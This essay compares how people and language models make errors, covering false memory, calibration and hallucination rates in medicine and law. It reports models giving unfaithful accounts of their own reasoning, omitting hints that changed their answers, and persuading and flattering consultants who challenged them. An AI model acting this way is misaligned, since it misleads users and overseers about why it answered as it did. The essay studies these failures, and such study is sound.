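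These failures may not reflect the kind of failed checking that Moscovitch sees in confabulating patients. De Langis and colleagues caution that the models may have had trouble with the idea of a "centre" letter, and that any single test is weak evidence about a model's internal processes. They also excluded reasoning models and did not ask the others to work step by step, because the human versions of the tests require quick reactions. We can therefore infer little from the scores about current chatbots that write out intermediate steps before answering.

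In a classic test designed to produce false memories, a person hears a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later often remembers hearing "sleep", which was not on it. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) adapted the test for GPT-4.1, using 12 lists of 15 words that followed the selection and order that the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott published in 1995. But the test reveals little about a model's memory if the list is still in its input. A closer equivalent would test whether a model can distinguish a statement in its training data from a similar one that was not there.

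A model's training text may also have included the test and discussion of its lists, which could lead the model to give the expected human answer or to avoid it.

### Leading questions and lost sources

De Boer and colleagues compare Loftus and Palmer's question about cars that "smashed" into each other with a prompt such as "Explain why vaccines cause autism". Each contains an assumption that can lead to a false answer. They say models are more likely to answer falsely and confidently when a prompt makes such an assumption, but give no figures for how often this happens.

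A misleading question can affect a person for longer than it affects a model. Loftus and Palmer's students still reported broken glass a week later, so the question had apparently changed what they remembered or how they reconstructed it. A false premise in a prompt affects what the model writes in that conversation, but it does not normally change the connections formed in training, so the next user starts afresh. Some chatbots can save information about a user between conversations, so a false premise could return, but only for that user. A lawyer who absorbs a client's mistaken assumption, however, might repeat it to somebody else.

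People and models also lose track of where information came from. A person who has forgotten a source infers a likely one, and a model answering from training alone can only do the same. A chatbot that searches the web can draw on the page as it answers and link to it. De Boer and colleagues mention Perplexity, a search tool that cites its sources, as an example. Such a chatbot can identify its sources better than an adviser speaking from memory, provided that the page supports the answer.

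People and models make different kinds of mistakes about sources. An honest adviser who has forgotten where he read something will often say "I saw it somewhere" or name the wrong book. A model can produce an author, title, journal, year and page number for an article that nobody wrote. Citations follow a regular format, and each part makes some continuations likely, so the model can complete one whether or not the article exists. Precise details from a person usually suggest that he has looked something up, and clients who assume the same of a chatbot will trust wrong answers.

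Baethge and Jergas found that medical writers misreport their sources, but the misquoted articles usually exist, so a reader can look them up and see what they really say. A reader can't do this when the article is invented.

### Invented reasons

The closest similarity may be in how people and models explain their own answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. Some internal steps estimated the total, while others used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

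The model had not added the numbers that way. It had probably learned the explanation from texts in which people describe addition, while its own method developed separately as training adjusted its connections. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did something similar when they chose stockings because of their position but gave quality as the reason. In both cases, the process that produced the explanation had no access to the process that produced the answer, and drew on general knowledge of what a good reason sounds like. The similarity lies in this relation between answer and explanation, so it does not require neurons and computer chips to be alike.

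Reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, can also give a misleading account of how they reached an answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking the same questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning often did not mention it. Omitting an influence is not quite the same as inventing a reason, but it would still give readers a false idea of why the model answered as it did.

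These experiments can establish more than the human ones because Chen and colleagues could ask the same model the same question and change only the hint. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the effect of position from many shoppers' choices.

A false account of how someone reached an answer may still contain a good argument for it. Carrying the 1 shows that 36 plus 59 is 95, even if the person or model giving that explanation got the answer another way. If the ferry client asks her lawyer or a chatbot why the deadline is three years, she needs a statute that supports the figure more than she needs an accurate account of how they arrived at it. She can check the statute, and she should not treat a fluent explanation as evidence that anyone has already checked it.

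### Can a model check its answer?

Marcus's claim that models "NEVER fact-check" fairly described chatbots that answered directly from their training. De Boer and colleagues made a similar claim in June 2026, writing that systems such as ChatGPT cannot verify facts in real time and depend entirely on learned associations. This was out of date as a general claim, because chatbots can now search the web, consult documents and run short programs to check calculations. The article also describes tools that retrieve sources or have several models criticise one another's answers.

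A chatbot that finds the ferry deadline in the statute has, in practice, checked it much as a lawyer would by opening the statute book. Either can still find the wrong provision or misread the right one. Part of Marcus's objection still holds, because the model also relies on prediction to decide whether to search and to interpret the results. Running a program to test a calculation is a more independent check, but only if the model has set up the right calculation.

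De Boer and colleagues compare these checks with cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether other people share it. The comparison is somewhat useful in practice because it suggests looking outside the system that produced the error. It is limited, though, because several copies of one model may agree because they learned the same falsehood.

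### Self-image and copies

Neisser suspected that ambition had helped to shape Dean's flattering memories of his meetings with Nixon. Marcus points out that a model has no career or past conduct to defend. Human reconstructions should therefore tend to favour the speaker, at least when their reputation is involved, while a model's errors should tend towards whatever was common in its training text or earned good ratings in post-training. Either tendency could produce the same wrong answer, so one would have to compare many errors to see the difference.

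Hinton points out another difference in the Queen's University lecture that Stellar Moments summarises. He explains that the same digital model can run on many machines, whereas one person's connection strengths are useless in another person's brain. He presents this as a great advantage for learning, because thousands of copies can study different material and combine what they learn, but it also means that they can share a mistake.

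Human advisers can share mistakes too, like the tax preparers who wrongly thought a client needed the carer's Social Security number. But they learned the rules in different places, and some would have come across the correct one. If a model has learned the wrong deadline for ferry accident claims, it may give that deadline to every client who asks a similar question. Once the developer discovers the error, it can be corrected for all of them at once. Until then, a client who doubts the answer will learn more by asking a lawyer than by asking the same chatbot again in a new conversation.

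## Can the speaker tell it may be wrong, and is the client warned?

If the ferry client's lawyer says "three years, I think, but let me look it up", she knows the figure is doubtful. She gets that warning only if he senses he might be wrong and lets her know. A chatbot can fail at either point too. The program may contain nothing that marks the answer as a guess, or it may give the answer a low probability and still print a confident sentence.

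One answer can't show whether a speaker's confidence is justified, since someone who is rightly 90 per cent sure will still be wrong one time in ten. Over many answers, researchers can measure calibration, which is how closely the speaker's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose three lawyers, Ames, Bell and Cole, each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Lawyer | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
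|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 90% | 100 | 60 | 30 points |
| Bell | 60% | 100 | 60 | None |
| Cole | 90% | 50 | 45 | None |
| Cole | 30% | 50 | 15 | None |

Ames is overconfident by 30 points. Bell is perfectly calibrated, but he doesn't help clients tell which of his answers to distrust. Cole is also calibrated, and his clients know which half of his answers to check.

Calibration does not capture a difference between Bell and Cole, so researchers also measure discrimination. This is how often a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ames and Bell score 50 per cent, which is chance, and Cole scores 81 per cent.

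### Doctors' and lawyers' confidence

In one experiment, 118 American internists (doctors who specialise in adult medicine) diagnosed four written cases online. They read each case in stages, and at every stage they named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3 per cent of the easier cases right and 5.8 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

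A rating of 6.4 is not quite a claim to be right 64 per cent of the time, so we can't subtract one figure from the other as we can for Ames. But these doctors were about a tenth as likely to be right on the hard cases as on the easier ones, and felt nearly as sure. The more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested, so misplaced confidence could keep a doctor from ordering the test that would expose the mistake. They asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, which suggests they noticed some of the difficulty.

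In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, doctors in specialist training also showed only some signs of knowing when they were wrong. They found the cases they misdiagnosed more complex and put more effort into them. Yet they wanted to consult another source for 68 per cent of their wrong diagnoses and 59 per cent of their right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A patient could not have picked out the best of these doctors by their confidence, because differences in average confidence accounted for only 3 per cent of the differences in average accuracy.

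Lawyers have to estimate their chances whenever they advise a client whether to sue or settle. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers from 44 American states to pick a case that was heading for trial, state the least they would count as a win, and estimate the probability of achieving it. Once the case was over, the researchers compared the outcome with that goal. They also asked the lawyers whether they had met their goal, without reminding them of what they had said.

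| Lawyers for | Average forecast | Met the goal | Later said they had met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People bringing civil claims | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| People defending civil claims | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| The prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| People accused of crimes | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All 481 | 64% | 57% | 66% |

The overall gap was a modest seven points, but it was 13 for people in the ferry client's position. The average also combines errors in both directions. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45 per cent or less gave an average estimate of 27 per cent, but succeeded 48 per cent of the time. Civil lawyers who put theirs above 75 per cent gave an average estimate of 81 per cent, but succeeded 63 per cent of the time. A client had reason to be more hopeful with a confident lawyer than a pessimistic one, but the difference in success was much smaller than the forecasts implied.

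Experience did not make the forecasts more accurate. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice forecast 63 per cent and achieved 55, while those with less forecast 65 and achieved 57. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may take harder cases, or may stay overconfident because lawyers need to look confident. The last column of the table points to another possibility, that lawyers do not learn from a disappointing result because they remember it as the one they had aimed for, much as John Dean remembered giving a warning he never gave. Two thirds of those who fell short said they were pleased with the outcome.

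Before making a forecast, some of the lawyers were asked to think of reasons why they might fail. This did not help either, as their average estimate was 64.3 per cent, the same as the other lawyers'.

These results come from the 56 per cent of participants whom the researchers could follow to the end. Many of the others dropped out because their trials had been postponed. A forecast also differs from a statement of law, because a verdict depends on a judge, a jury and an opponent, whereas the ferry deadline is already in the statute. The lawyers gave their estimates to researchers rather than to clients. Loftus and a colleague had argued earlier that lawyers need to display confidence to attract and keep clients. If so, clients may hear even more optimistic estimates.

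### Acting on a doubt

Most of these tests leave out what an adviser can do in his office when he feels unsure. He can hesitate, open a book or call a colleague, and the client may see him do it.

How much looking up an answer helps an adviser depends partly on the source, and a poor one can leave him more confident but still wrong. In *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource*, 59 clinicians looked up answers either on a local reference site or elsewhere on the web. With the local site, the odds of a correct answer were about six times as high. The clinicians were also faster, more confident, and less often confident in a wrong answer.

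Feedback can help advisers judge when to look something up, but perhaps only on easy cases, where they need that help least. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports that on easy cases, interns' confidence accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in their accuracy without feedback and 22 per cent with the most effective kind. On difficult cases, the figure stayed at 1 or 2 per cent whatever feedback they received.

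### What a model computes and what it prints

A language model's probabilities provide a measure of confidence that isn't available for people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions. For trivia questions, they showed a small version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true".

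These numbers were informative. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher number 75 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 78 per cent for GPT-4o. The numbers were less well calibrated, since the two older models were overconfident and GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident. All three models are now well behind current systems, so these scores are out of date, but a chatbot's user still normally reads only the sentence and does not see the number.

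A model's confidence score can show that an answer is an arbitrary guess, but it can't expose a mistake the model has learned well. Similarly, the Canadian financial advisers' sincerity was no guide to the quality of their funds.

A user can ask the chatbot how sure it is, and it will give a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident". It generates this reply like any other text rather than reading it from its internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which such stated confidence was less accurate than those probabilities, although careful prompting sometimes produced well-calibrated figures for short answers.

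Developers can also train a model to abstain. OpenAI compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer about half the questions. Of the answers each model gave, 24 per cent were right for o4-mini and 46 per cent for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model's answers therefore deserved more trust, but on these questions more than half of them were still wrong.

When a model declines to answer when unsure, its remaining errors can be harder to spot. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* points out that as models express doubt more often, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. The detection methods the paper re-tested missed these more often than errors about which the model could express doubt.

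The doctors in training worked harder on the cases they got wrong but did not look for help significantly more often. Similarly, the models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than their text did. In both cases, there was some information about likely error, but much of it never reached the person who needed it. But the causes differ. A lawyer may hide his doubts to keep a client, whereas a model's text reflects what training rewarded, and most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

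### What readers make of an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues then tested what people can learn from the text alone. They showed 122 Americans the models' answers with their ordinary explanations, but not the internal numbers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants had no special knowledge of the topics.

On the multiple-choice questions, they overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 59 or 60 per cent with each model, compared with 50 for guessing and at least 75 for the models' own confidence estimates.

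The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many that were difficult for the models, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its set right. People who had formed their expectations on easier questions would have guessed too high. But this does not explain why they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of the internal numbers. They also varied the length of the replies. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

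Participants trusted answers less when the text expressed doubt. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation least. Longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a difference the researchers do not regard as real.

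A long answer, like a precisely detailed one, may suggest that a lawyer has looked into the matter, but a model can write 115 words to support a wrong answer as easily as to support a right one.

Expressing doubt in words is more promising. When the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these judgments from existing data and did not test a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time. The ferry client would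 be better placed than the participants, because she could consult a lawyer after a warning.

### Legal advice without a label

For *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on ones people had asked online, and collected answers from ChatGPT-4o and three lawyers. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

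| Participants | Told who wrote it? | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78, in a repeat | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were somewhat more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice when they weren't told who had written it. When the source was labelled, they showed no clear preference, even though they knew which answers came from a lawyer. Another 110 participants told the two kinds of text apart at a rate better than chance. People can evidently notice a difference in style without treating it as a reason for caution.

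The researchers did not score the advice for accuracy, so we can't say that participants preferred the worse answers. The lawyers were also working outside their usual setting. They were unpaid, had to be brief and could not question the client, and the researchers cut passages in which the lawyers restated the facts. A real client would see the lawyer's face and could ask what the lawyer meant.

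One question illustrates how a good warning can look like a weakness. Somebody wrote that his father got a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law" after the father "rode" over a speed bump and blocked the road. ChatGPT took the name of the law from the question and explained what that section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer wrote that he presumed the father had been driving a car, and that the notice came under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. His advice depended on whether a traffic order covered that road.

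The lawyer's "I presume" and "if" showed the client which facts to confirm. They also made his answer sound less certain than ChatGPT's, which gave no hint that the client might have the wrong law. A reader who wants a firm answer will rate the lawyer lower for these words, though they ought to raise his credibility. The ratings don't show whether participants did this.

### Challenging the answer

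A dissatisfied client can push back, as Senator Baker did with Dean. When consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4, the model used more persuasion the more they objected, which Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described in May 2026 as "persuasion bombing".

Axios called it a Harvard study, but the paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, is by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and three colleagues, who work at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick. Walsh describes it in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for the business school where Kellogg works. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. Walsh counts 72 consultants who tried to check the model's answers, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs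 Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, so the two figures may be compatible.

When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4's first reply added statistics and other material supporting it. If he persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be open, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mixture of logical argument, friendliness and claims to credibility. Some replies told the consultant he was right ("correct in your assessment"), and others said he was at fault for not supplying the data.

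Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023, that the task may have had no correct answer, and that a model asked to justify itself will imitate how people respond to that request. A student might defend an analysis in the same way, and nobody would call it manipulation. Downes's point about the task matters most, because a good consultant should hold to a sound recommendation under questioning.

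The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, reported on a related 2023 experiment that four of the paper's six authors helped to design. Consultants who used GPT-4 for business problem solving did 23 per cent worse than those who worked without it. Even participants warned that the tool could be wrong did not challenge its output, so a general warning seems to do little when an answer looks plausible.

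We would need to compare a chatbot's responses when it is right and when it is wrong to know whether a client can learn anything by arguing with it. If it defends right and wrong answers equally well, she learns nothing from its persistence. She may learn just as little when it gives way. Axios describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot says that the user is "exactly right" and then makes another mistake. Dean was more informative when he retreated under questioning, because he withdrew particular claims that he found he could not remember.

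Current chatbots can search for the statute when challenged, which GPT-4 could not do in a closed exchange about invented brands. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat, where more of the model's prose cannot sway the result, still seems sound for the ferry client.

### Which cues carry over

People are not very good at judging when a human adviser is wrong, and an adviser's confidence is only a rough guide. A client who trusts a chatbot because it sounds sure is making a mistake she might also make with a lawyer, but with the chatbot she loses the evidence that a lawyer gives apart from his words. A lawyer who answers a routine question at once and then slows down when asked about the ferry shows her where he knows less. A chatbot may write both answers at the same speed and in the same tone. If it pauses to search or to work through intermediate steps, the delay shows that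 it did more processing, but it may still have found the wrong provision.

A chatbot's past reliability is also a less dependable guide than a lawyer's. A client whose lawyer has been right about several injury claims can reasonably expect him to know when a case is unusual, or at least to know someone who would. A chatbot's good answers about ordinary accidents may reflect how often its training text discusses them, so they are no reason to trust it about accidents at sea. Axios warns that if these systems become accurate often enough, people may stop checking them. Rare questions would then be the most dangerous, because the client would trust the answers as much as she had learned to trust answers to common questions.

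Of the warning signs a client might get from a human professional, an explicit "I'm not sure" carries over best to chatbots. It should make the client check the answer whoever says it, and the experiments suggest that people do take notice. The absence of such a phrase is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, whether it comes from a professional or a chatbot. With a professional, the client can also watch whether he reaches for a reference book, which she can't do with a chatbot.

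## Who makes more false statements on the same task?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told journalists that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". He offered this as a suspicion and said the answer depended on how hallucination was measured. According to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana, he was arguing that hallucination would not stop AI from reaching human-level intelligence. He pointed out that broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes too.

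Anthropic's CEO gave little evidence for his claim that AI hallucinates less than humans. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he cited internal tests in which models such as Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes, but the article names no study. A quiz would favour the model because its training text covers far more trivia than any one person has read, whereas an adviser answers questions in his own field and can look things up. TechCrunch noted that the claim is hard to verify because most tests of hallucination compare models only with one another.

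To test it on the ferry question, we would give the same client's story to a group of lawyers and to a chatbot, and let both consult the statutes. Graders who know the law, but not who wrote each answer, would count wrong deadlines, invented cases and missing warnings separately, because a single quality score can hide a large difference in any of them. They would also estimate the harm from each error, since a misspelt street name and a lapsed claim each count as one. The closest studies are mostly about hospital paperwork.

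### Discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay for whoever treats the patient next. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 of these summaries from a university hospital in San Francisco with versions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the notes staff had made during each stay. Two hospitalists checked both versions against the notes without knowing which was which, and recorded inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations (content with no basis in the notes).

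| Average errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model made 60 per cent more errors than the doctors, but about four fifths of the difference was due to omissions. The model averaged 1.16 false or unsupported statements per summary, and the doctors averaged 0.96. The model made significantly more inaccurate statements, but the small difference in hallucinations could be due to chance.

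The hallucination count may be unfair to the doctors. They had treated these patients, so they could add true details that were missing from the notes, and the reviewers would have recorded these as hallucinations. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility but also think some doctors may have misremembered the stay. GPT-4 Turbo had only the notes, so any detail it added about the patient was at best a guess.

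The reviewers also rated how much harm each error could do, on a scale from 0 to 7. The model's errors and the doctors' were about equally harmful on average (1.35 and 1.34). The model's summaries as a whole scored worse, at 0.84 against 0.36, probably because they contained more errors. Both of these scores are below 1, which stands for mild distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by the doctors, scored 4 or more, which means they could do permanent harm. Ten of these were omissions, one was an inaccuracy, and none were inventions.

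This is the best direct comparison in medicine because it counts inventions separately and checks the doctors' and the model's summaries against the same records. But it covers only hospital stays of three to six days, and GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. The doctors also wrote their summaries during ordinary work, not for a test. In a survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 44 per cent of hospitalists said they were too busy to write good summaries.

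In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using GPT-4o for 292 patients at a Dutch hospital. Two clinicians rated each pair of summaries without knowing their source. They found the model's summaries less complete but about equally correct, with a median correctness score of 5 out of 5 for both, and they reported no hallucinations.

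That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the raters did not see the patients' records. An invented blood test would have looked real to them. Where the two summaries disagreed, the raters could notice the conflict but not tell which version was right. The study is therefore poor evidence of whether the summaries were true, though it is good evidence of how they read to a colleague. Even so, both raters trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5 per cent of cases and the model's in 85.3 per cent. Mehri and colleagues suggest that the raters may have recognised the model's style.

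The model's summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204, so the same number of false statements per summary would mean a higher rate per word for the model. Short summaries can also leave out too much. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and half of those did not adequately describe the course of the illness.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older study, did find a difference in correctness between emergency doctors' and a model's notes for the colleagues who take over a patient. Raters gave the top mark for correctness in 91 per cent of their ratings of the doctors' notes and 65 per cent of those of the model's.

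### Notes from a recorded consultation

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former American soldiers, gave 11 of these tools and 18 clinicians the same recordings of five staged visits. This avoids the problem with the San Francisco doctors, who knew more about their patients than the notes contained. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

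UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that clinicians' notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes in all five cases. The scribes scored lower on accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The gap was widest for a patient with acute back pain, where The Hospitalist gives average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the scribes.

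TechTarget reports that the recordings included background noise, voices muffled by face masks and speakers whose first language was not English, and that the scribes performed less consistently than the clinicians in those conditions. As with Whisper's invented words, the cause may be faulty transcription more than faulty writing. The 50-point scale also combines accuracy with qualities such as organisation, so the 23.5-point gap does not show how many false statements the scribes made. Nor does an average over 11 tools show how well the best of them did.

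In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), by Jaideep Talwalkar and colleagues, all 104 first-year medical students at Yale examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note about the visit. Afterwards, 47 of them received an AI scribe's note on the same visit and could use it to revise their own. Older students scored both versions without knowing which notes were revisions. The paper supports a narrower claim than Axios made in its 2026 report on the study, which said that the scribes' notes "often omitted important details", including how long patients had had their symptoms.

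Nobody scored the scribe's notes, so the study does not show whether the scribe or the students made more errors. Talwalkar and colleagues thought earlier work had established the quality of such notes, and did not expect anyone to use one without checking it. The detail about symptoms comes from one investigator's later review of a single section, the "chief complaint", which states why the patient came. That section gave the duration of the symptoms in only 8 of the 47 scribe notes, though the other 39 may have given it elsewhere.

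After the students saw the scribe's notes and revised their own, the number with a fully acceptable chief complaint fell from 21 of 47 to 16, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from 3 to 7. The change is of borderline statistical significance, and scores for the other sections hardly changed. If the change is real, some students made a correct note worse by following the scribe's shorter version, even though they had met the patient and the scribe had only the audio. More than half of the students had agreed in a survey that the scribe left out important details.

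### Legal research

The most favourable comparison for AI comes from law. In July 2025, *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the American AI-testing company Vals AI, compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered in writing within two weeks, using any research tool that did not rely on generative AI. Neither side could ask for more information. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing its source.

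Accuracy made up 50 per cent of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40 per cent, and presentation 10 per cent. The four products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, compared with 69 per cent for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78 to 81 per cent on questions they could answer. The lawyers scored 71 per cent on accuracy, according to a press release from Alexi carried by Business Wire.

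The graders worked from model answers and took marks off for missing elements, and the lawyers wrote shorter answers than the products, so the lawyers' score does not mean that they gave false answers 29 per cent of the time. The lawyers also received fewer zeros, and Vals AI concludes that they more often gave a correct answer that earned only partial credit. But a zero does not always indicate a false statement, because two of the products returned nothing for technical reasons, seven times in total. The scores do not show who made more false statements because they do not count wrong statements separately.

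When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or statute, it sometimes said so and then answered from its training anyway. Such answers could earn partial credit, so the test, like most benchmarks, partly rewarded guessing.

The organisers accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction in one question and noticed only after the answers were in. The lawyers and three of the four products pointed out the mistake and answered under the correct law. The organisers dropped the question from the scores, and one question proves little, but the mistake resembles that of a client who describes a fall on the stairs without mentioning that it happened on a ferry. Every participant except ChatGPT did considerably worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

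Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75 per cent of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. That would put the products about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the published lead is between 5 and 9. The margins must come from some other comparison, perhaps with the best product on each question, so the 31 points should not be taken as the typical advantage.

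The products in the report may also be better than average. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Earlier tests made legal AI look much worse. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, reported that specialist legal research tools hallucinated on at least one in six questions, and that general chatbots in a previous study had done so on 58 to 82 per cent of legal questions. These figures are now dated. They also cannot be compared with the later scores to measure progress, because one in six is the share of answers containing a hallucination, while an accuracy score of 80 per cent reflects marks lost for any reason.

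By October 2025, Vals AI knew of more than 370 cases worldwide in which legal practitioners had used AI to prepare court documents that contained invented citations or incorrect law. We can't calculate an error rate from this count because nobody knows how many documents practitioners prepared with AI and got right. The count also includes only errors that somebody caught. Judges and opposing lawyers look up citations in court documents, but nobody checks what a client reads at home, such as an answer about a ferry deadline.

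Amodei's suspicion has some support from legal research but none from the medical comparisons, where the models at best matched the clinicians. He may still be right about today's models, since every model in the discharge and legal studies is more than a year old.

### Rates for newer models

Tests published in 2026 cover more recent models, but they compare them with one another and not with people. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers count as an error and what they divide the number of errors by.

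*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. A package is a ready-made component that programmers download by name, and if a model invents one, a criminal can publish harmful code under that name. The models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned. The best of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, did about as well as the best model from 2024.

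GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by that measure but the lowest share of requests that led to an invented package, at 2.15 per cent, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests. Excluding refusals, about 3.1 per cent of its answers included an invented package. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the 3.1 per cent figure, while someone comparing the total number of bad recommendations needs the lower one.

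Models invent less when they have the relevant documents. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored databases of company accounts, hospital records and behavioural data and reported their findings. Most of the models made only claims that the data supported. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made unsupported claims in 4.1 per cent of its findings and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.9 per cent. On the company accounts, which are closest to a financial adviser's work, the rates were 5.0 and 2.6 per cent. Some of the inventions in the hospital data occurred because the models had requested a limited number of rows, received an incomplete list of a patient's medicines, and added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same illness.

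*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on stroke care in Japanese and found that hallucinations became rarer within a year. Seven models tested in October 2025 produced a total of 19 answers with hallucinations, nine of them from OpenAI's o3. Nine models tested in June 2026 produced six such answers, none of them from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The evaluation counted "critical mistakes" separately from hallucinations, and the models ranked differently on the two measures. The model o3 had the most hallucinations but no critical mistakes. Qwen3-Max had one hallucination and two critical mistakes, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no hallucinations and one critical mistake. The model with the fewest hallucinations was therefore not necessarily the safest for a patient to use.

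Other tests use questions that researchers chose because models often get them wrong. Error rates on these tests can be far higher than the rate an ordinary user encounters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 50 per cent of the questions on a hard test wrong and 1 per cent of all others. If 2 per cent of the questions people ask are that hard, the overall error rate is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1, or just under 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on the test. Both figures are correct, but a client with an unusual question, such as one about a fall at sea, faces a risk closer to the higher one.

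Hard tests are still useful for seeing how models fail. *HalluHard* (2026) asked several questions in each conversation and always requested citations. On research questions, GPT-5 gave 299 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 16 of them later. The newer GPT-5.2 gave 166 but repeated 34. A user who sees the same incorrect reference again may take the repetition as confirmation.

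### Fewer errors, more harm

The harm from false advice depends on the error rate, how many people receive the advice, and how many of them notice the error in time. In an invented example, lawyers in a region answer 10,000 questions about deadlines a year and get 6 per cent wrong, while a chatbot gets only 3 per cent wrong. People notice 70 per cent of the lawyers' errors before the deadline passes, because a colleague reads the file or the lawyer checks the statute when drafting the claim, but they notice only 20 per cent of the chatbot's errors. Every client who acts on an unnoticed error loses her claim.

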